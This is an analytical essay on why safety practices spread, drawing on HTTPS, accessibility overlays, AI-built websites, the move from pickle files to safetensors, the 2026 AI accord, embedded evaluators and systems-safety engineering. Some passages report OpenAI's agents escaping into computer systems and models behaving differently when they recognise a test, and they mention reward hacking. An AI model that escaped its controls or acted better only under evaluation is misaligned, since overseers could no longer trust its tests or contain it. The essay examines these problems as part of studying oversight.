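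Overlays appeal to site owners because they take minutes to install and give the owner something to show a lawyer. But the software has to guess what an unlabelled box is for, and it may be wrong. The European Disability Forum has also warned that overlays can interfere with the tools many disabled people already use to enlarge or read text. BITV-Test, a German testing service, now refuses to certify any site that uses an overlay. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission required accessiBe, one of the largest providers, to pay $1 million over claims that its product could make any website comply with WCAG.

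Adopting an overlay is almost purely nominal if the site's owner buys it and then stops looking for faults. It could be more than nominal if the owner used the overlay for a few weeks while developers repaired the site. HTTP Archive found overlays on about 2% of desktop sites but only 0.2% of the 1,000 most visited. It interprets this as a sign that well-resourced organisations are moving away from overlays, but the figures can't show that, because many of those organisations may never have used one. Overlays are also too rare to explain why the web as a whole has improved so little.

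### Does AI-written code help or harm?

According to Agiledrop, WebAIM's 2026 report suggests that AI-assisted coding contributed to the latest rise in errors. The timing fits, but an automated scan can't show whether AI wrote a page. HTTP Archive's data suggest otherwise. Sites with .ai addresses scored better than all others except .edu and .gov, and the companies behind them probably used AI to build them. Those companies also tend to be new and well funded, which could explain the result just as well.

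Suh and Malek (2025), in *Human or LLM?*, had two AI models summarise the code for pages from ten real websites. Separate copies of the models then rebuilt the code from the summaries, with no mention of accessibility. The AI versions were often more accessible than the human originals, especially in contrast and image descriptions, but the models did poorly with ARIA. The models worked from detailed descriptions of pages that people had already designed, so they may do worse when they build a site from scratch.

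Huq and colleagues tested that harder task in 2026. They had three coding agents, running four models, build 90 websites from written requests for a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal. Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test, but none was fully accessible. All 90 had text with too little contrast, and the average site had about 80 faulty elements. That number isn't comparable with WebAIM's 56, because the team used three tools, tested whole visits instead of home pages, and chose sites with many difficult components. The study had no human-built versions of the same sites, so it can't show that people would have done better.

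Almost half of the agents with readable reasoning mentioned accessibility in their working records. The agents spent nearly half of their actions checking their work, but none of the 90 ran an accessibility test. They checked what the request had asked for, as a hurried developer would. Average scores ranged from 84.8 to 92.9 out of 100 depending on the model, but telling the agents to reason for longer made no clear difference.

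Huq and colleagues then had the agents rebuild 24 of the sites with a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent can consult while it works. A general accessibility skill raised the average score from 88.1 to 92.1, and the blind testers found fewer problems in five of nine comparisons and more in one. But the share of functional tests passed fell from 97% to 78%. A narrower skill, which came with scripts for checking contrast, cut the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4%, and the sites still passed 94% of functional tests. Some of these differences are due to chance, since the same agent given the same request three times produced scores about seven points apart.

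Some of the agents' repairs also created new barriers. The general skill led several agents to add hidden descriptions for screen readers that didn't match the words on the screen. On one site built without any skill, a button that displayed the site's brand also had a mismatched hidden name, "Go to course catalog". Someone who controls a computer by voice would say the visible words, and the button might not respond.

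AI tools could still spread accessible code more widely than training has, because a few companies decide what the tools do by default. Mowar and colleagues built an assistant that suggests accessible code without being asked and reminds developers of the steps they must complete by hand. Developers who used it were significantly more likely to produce accessible pages. A coding agent could run an accessibility check on every site it builds, including sites for customers who have never heard of WCAG. It would have to rerun the functional tests after each accessibility fix, because customers will probably turn the check off if its fixes break their sites.

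## What do security and accessibility suggest for alignment practices?

HTTPS now protects most of the pages that people load. Yet about half of popular home pages still have a form field without a label, though a label takes minutes to add and a free tool can find the missing ones. So a practice that is easy to adopt and test can still fail to spread. HTTPS also had help from hosting companies, which switched it on for their customers, and from browsers, which warned visitors about sites that lacked it. If AI safety practices spread the same way, the most successful should be those that are on by default or save the developer from a quick and obvious loss. Builders' choices so far mostly fit this pattern, but the comparison is much weaker for the severe harms that most worry the safety community.

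### Seven practices compared

The table rates each practice from the point of view of a small company, such as the one building the clinic's booking assistant. An automatic test can show, without anyone's judgement, whether the developer has done the job.

| Practice | Benefit to the adopter | Cost | Visible to peers? | Available as a default? | Automatic test? | Penalty for omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
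| HTTPS | Protects logins and payments | Close to nothing since 2015 | Yes, in any browser | Yes, from many hosting companies | Yes | A warning that can drive visitors away |
| Static analysis | Finds faults early | Free tools, but hours of sorting warnings | Mostly within the team | Sometimes, during code review | Yes, with false alarms | Usually none, unless an employer requires it |
| Accessible labels | Extra customers, whom developers rarely notice | Minutes per form | Hardly | In some website builders | Yes, for a missing label | A small risk of a lawsuit |
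| Guardrail models | Fewer embarrassing answers | Some delay, and some harmless messages blocked | Hardly | Partly, from the model's provider | Partly | Complaints or bad publicity |
| Product evaluations | Safer updates | Staff time to write and maintain tests | Hardly | No, because each product needs its own | Only once someone sets a pass mark | Usually none |
| Limits on agents' permissions | Prevents expensive mistakes | Little work, but a less useful agent | Mostly within the team | Yes, in many agent tools | Yes, by trying a forbidden action | Damage to the company's own data |
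| Interpretability audits | Little for ordinary faults | Specialists, computing power and access to weights | Only when laboratories publish them | No | No | None |

Accessible labels take little effort to add and there are good tests for them, but they do badly on almost every other criterion and have barely spread. Defaults can matter a lot. Facebook's developers ignored a static analysis tool's warnings when they came as a list, but fixed most of them when the tool posted them as comments during code review. Defaults, quick benefits and likely penalties therefore seem to affect adoption more than low effort or good tests do.

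On that basis, limits on agents' permissions should spread fastest of the four AI practices, because agent tools often include them and a company that skips them may lose its own data. In a survey by Amplify Partners, permission limits and human approval were the most common guardrails, which fits this prediction. But the survey also found that agents with permission to change records had become much more common. Developers seem to keep the limits but loosen them as agents improve. The HTTPS example doesn't show this problem, because a website has no reason to encrypt less as it improves.

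Guardrail models probably reach most products through the provider's own filters, with fewer teams adding one themselves. There is little evidence for this. Frontier laboratories filter their models, and Gao and colleagues left filtering out of their survey because so few of the developers they interviewed mentioned it. Neither fact shows how many products run their own filter.

Product evaluations are likely to spread slowly and stay informal, because nobody can supply a ready-made test of whether a booking assistant recognises chest pain. Consistent with this, most agent teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues had no benchmark set. Interpretability audits would be expected to hardly spread beyond the laboratories, and they haven't, but this was easy to predict because most developers have no access to them.

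Three of the four predictions fit the evidence, but this is weaker support than it seems, because anyone who fills in such a table in 2026 already knows roughly how much builders use each practice and can easily adjust the ratings to match. Three older practices are also too few to separate the effects of six factors. A change of default is better evidence because researchers can compare people's habits before and after it. AI developers have recently been through such a change.

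### From pickle files to safetensors

A trained model is mostly a collection of numbers, and developers need a file format to share it. For years most of them used pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that the computer carries out while loading it, so an attacker can hide a command in an ordinary-looking model. Loading the file runs the command, which might steal passwords or delete everything on the machine. According to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), security specialists had publicised the danger since 2011. Developers kept using pickle because it was convenient and because PyTorch, the main library for building models, relied on it.

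In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only a model's weights and a description of how to arrange them, so the file has no place for a command. Safetensors files also load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

Hugging Face first tried to make switching to Safetensors easy. From November 2022, anyone could ask an online tool to convert a model, and the tool sent the owner a proposed change to accept or ignore. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) reports that owners had accepted only 13.9% of these proposals and that 83.5% were still open. Some owners worried that conversion might damage the model, and a few reported that it had. One developer who liked the new format wrote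 that the point was more to speed up loading than to take a precaution.

Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 older collections of model files that developers were still updating in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% came through the conversion tool. But 98.7% of the collections that added the new files also kept the old ones, and someone with older software could still load them.

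Hugging Face then made safetensors the default, so developers would use it without having to do anything. With the AI research groups EleutherAI and Stability AI, it commissioned an outside security audit, which found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. Its Transformers library, which many developers use to load and save models, began to choose safetensors files whenever both they and old-format files were present. On 31 October 2023, *Safetensors serialization by default* (Debut, 2023) made the library save in the new format too. According to the release note, *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, developers who wanted the old format had to add a setting.

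PyTorch followed on 29 January 2025. By default, its loader now rejects any function in a pickle file that isn't on an approved list, which PyTorch (2025) called an important security improvement. Its developers had begun warning of the change two versions earlier, and PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* illustrated the danger with a recent attack by an intern at ByteDance. Transformers then removed the option to save in the unsafe format. alm0stsurely's *The Breaking Change* (2026) describes repairing a popular fine-tuning tool that the removal broke. Hugging Face took 13 months to go from the first release to a safe default for saving, and more than three years to remove the alternative.

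New models have mostly moved away from pickle files, while most old ones have not been converted. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at model collections of any age with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained pickle files. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar popularity threshold to 10,023 collections created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that only 929 (9.3%) used pickle. The first figure includes years of old models and the second includes none, so the difference does not mean that pickle use fell from 45% to 9% in a year. Google made a similar change in Android, using safer programming languages for new code and leaving most of the old code alone.

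It is harder to say how much of this the defaults caused. Most of the safetensors files that owners added without the conversion tool appeared after November 2023, when the saving default changed, but that amounts to only about 18 changes. Developers also had their own reason to switch, because safetensors files load faster. GGUF, another format that avoids pickle's danger, gave them a similar reason, since it was designed to load and run models quickly. The best evidence that the defaults mattered is the contrast with the conversion tool, since most owners ignored the offer of a free conversion that took almost no effort.

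Safer defaults also met resistance. In a sample of 1,426 popular collections that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% included a model that PyTorch's safer loader couldn't open. Some libraries switched the safer loader off so that their users' models would keep working. Hugging Face reduced this risk by waiting to make safetensors the default until enough people had software that could read the new files. An AI provider that made stricter permissions the default would face the same problem, probably in a worse form, because a more restricted agent does less for its user, whereas a safetensors file holds the same numbers as the pickle file it replaces.

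### Which outside pressures reach product teams?

Browser warnings worked on website owners partly because they reached everyone who ran a site. The most prominent new pressure on AI companies, a voluntary accord with President Trump, covers six of them. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI's president. The accord calls for strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding".

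*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies have since agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have had a board committee meet to review compliance. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

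A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. Adoption is nominal until an auditor's findings change a model or a release. The audits do at least address a serious subject. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the controls should monitor models' alignment and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did that summer. The accord also suggests that its steps might later become law, which gives the companies a reason to make them work.

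The accord places no requirements on the clinic team. It also doesn't cover every large supplier. Microsoft and Amazon, which both rent AI models to other businesses through their cloud services, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. A product team might get a better model because of the accord, but it would have no new reason to test its own product.

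The same is true of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with some of its employees' access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

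Embedded evaluators can notice problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the escape of OpenAI's agents arose well before release, so a test just before launch could not have caught it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, examining training, testing and internal use for signs that models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

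Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Apollo won the right to explain publicly what its access did and didn't allow, so readers should be able to judge some of this themselves. Evaluators stand to gain from the idea that laboratories need more of them, but the point about timing holds regardless.

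European law will affect product teams directly, but later than planned. The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

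The EU had good reason to delay, because the technical standards developers would need weren't ready. But companies that prepared early have gained little over those that waited, and both may now expect further extensions. The Act also leaves out many ordinary products. An assistant that only books appointments may well fall outside the high-risk list, while one that decides which patients need urgent care may be on it, because the list includes emergency triage.

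Customers can act much sooner. A hospital group that wanted to buy the clinic team's assistant could refuse to sign until it had seen how many emergencies the assistant missed, and the team would probably start testing that week. Business customers already have this effect on security, as the many compliance certificates in the AI Agent Index suggest. Of all these pressures, procurement is the most likely to change what small developers do in the next year. But customers have to know what to ask for, because a company asked only whether it "performs AI safety testing" will say yes.

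### Where the comparison breaks down

There is no agreed test that shows a model is aligned, and a good score on today's tests may only show that the model is capable or that the questions were easy. By contrast, a browser can detect in a fraction of a second whether a connection is encrypted, and automated accessibility tools reliably find missing labels, though they miss most faults. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with established accounting rules, but the auditors hired under the accord will have to help work out what they are measuring.

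Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas a website doesn't add accessibility labels because WebAIM is scanning it. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Engineers wrote that deception deliberately, and other engineers could find it in the car's software, but a model might learn to act this way without anyone intending it. In earlier work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour, and Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Automatic tests helped HTTPS, but a similar test for alignment could be misleading.

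The worst harms are also rare and fall mostly on people outside the company. Suppose a safeguard costs a start-up $50,000 a year and removes a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a disaster that would cost the public $2 billion. It saves society $200,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But a start-up worth $5 million can lose no more than $5 million, so the safeguard saves its owners only $500 a year on average, and it is in their financial interest to go without it. These numbers are invented, but most others would also show a gap between what society saves and what the owners save.

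Website owners had a milder version of this problem, since attackers on an insecure connection mainly hurt visitors. Browser makers solved much of it by warning visitors about insecure sites, so the owners of those sites lost business. A comparable warning on an AI product would require a way to measure the product's risk.

Rare failures are also harder to learn from. Google could see memory flaws in Android falling and conclude that its approach was working. A safeguard against a disaster that has never happened can't be judged this way, because the count is zero with or without it. The history of web security is therefore a decent guide to practices that prevent frequent, recoverable faults, such as deleted records or leaked data. It offers little evidence about which practices would prevent a catastrophe, or whether builders would adopt them in time.

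### Lessons from systems-safety engineering

Aviation, nuclear power and defence have long had to prevent disasters too rare to learn about by trial and error. They use systems-safety engineering, which looks for accidents caused by interactions among machines, people and organisations. Nancy Leveson of MIT, one of the field's best-known researchers, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so checking each part separately can't establish it.

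The clinic's assistant could fail in this way. Suppose it correctly flags a message about chest pain and sends it to an inbox for urgent cases, which the receptionist reads every morning, as the instructions require. But the clinic is closed for a public holiday, and nobody has told the assistant. The patient waits two days even though every part of the system did what its designer asked. No test of the model would find this problem, but an engineer who traced the message from the patient to the doctor probably would.

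Supporters of this approach want AI companies to write safety cases, have independent people challenge them, and monitor a system as closely in use as during design. They also want named people to be legally accountable for safety decisions. Much of this work would be familiar to alignment researchers. For example, safety engineers routinely ask how a machine might follow an instruction in the most literal and unhelpful way possible, which is close to what alignment researchers call reward hacking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) already borrows from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries, and proposes that evaluators test whether the developer's specific safety claims are true.

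In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on a career in online platform safety, including at TikTok, to argue that adding safety after launch costs far more and works less well than designing it in. Vykhrest also warns that technical experts miss risks that are obvious to the people affected. Someone who has had a heart attack might tell the clinic team that it felt like indigestion, and six software developers may never think to write a test message describing that symptom.

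There are serious objections to using safety engineering methods on AI. Safety engineers normally begin by defining what a machine is for and the conditions it will work in, but a general-purpose model has no such limits. Their methods work best on hazards that people already understand, and AI researchers don't agree on what the main hazards are. A model may also behave better when it is being tested, which a valve can't do. These objections are much stronger for frontier models than for products like the clinic's assistant, which has a clear job, known users and a short list of ways it could hurt someone.

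Certifying a new airliner takes years, whereas a product team may change its model several times a year. A full safety case for each change would take too long, so the team would have to work out which parts of the argument the change affects and repeat only those. Other industries also had help that AI companies lack. In aviation, crashes are public and terrible, pilots share their passengers' danger, and regulators can ground an aircraft.

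Even in those industries, people can keep producing safety documents after they have stopped thinking critically about the risks. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. AI companies that copied the documents without giving anyone the time and authority to challenge them could expect similar results.

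### Could defaults do the persuading?

AI safety has one advantage over web accessibility, which is that a few providers supply the models behind most AI agents, while millions of people build websites with thousands of different tools. If those providers required confirmation before an agent deleted anything, most new products would have that protection within weeks, including products whose developers had never heard of AI safety. Similarly, people whose tools saved files in the safetensors format by default used it without having to be persuaded that pickle was dangerous.

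The same concentration would spread a bad default just as quickly as a good one. Providers also have to sell their models, and customers may prefer models that interrupt them less. A provider can set defaults for its own filters and tools, but not for systems its customers run, such as a clinic's urgent inbox.

Coding agents might reach further, because they work on the product itself. An agent asked to build a booking assistant could restrict the assistant's permissions, write 300 test messages about emergencies and rerun them after every change, without being told. That could remove most of the work that keeps small teams from running evaluations. So far agents don't do this reliably. When Huq and colleagues had agents build 90 websites, the agents ran no accessibility tests, because the requests hadn't mentioned any. Agents may also repeat bad practices from the old code they learned from.

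Providers could change this by instructing their coding agents to run such checks unless the user objects. It would be fairly easy to measure whether more products then had working tests. The clinic team would still have to decide how many missed emergencies should stop a launch. If the agent picked the number and nobody reviewed it, the evaluation would give the team no more control over its product than before.
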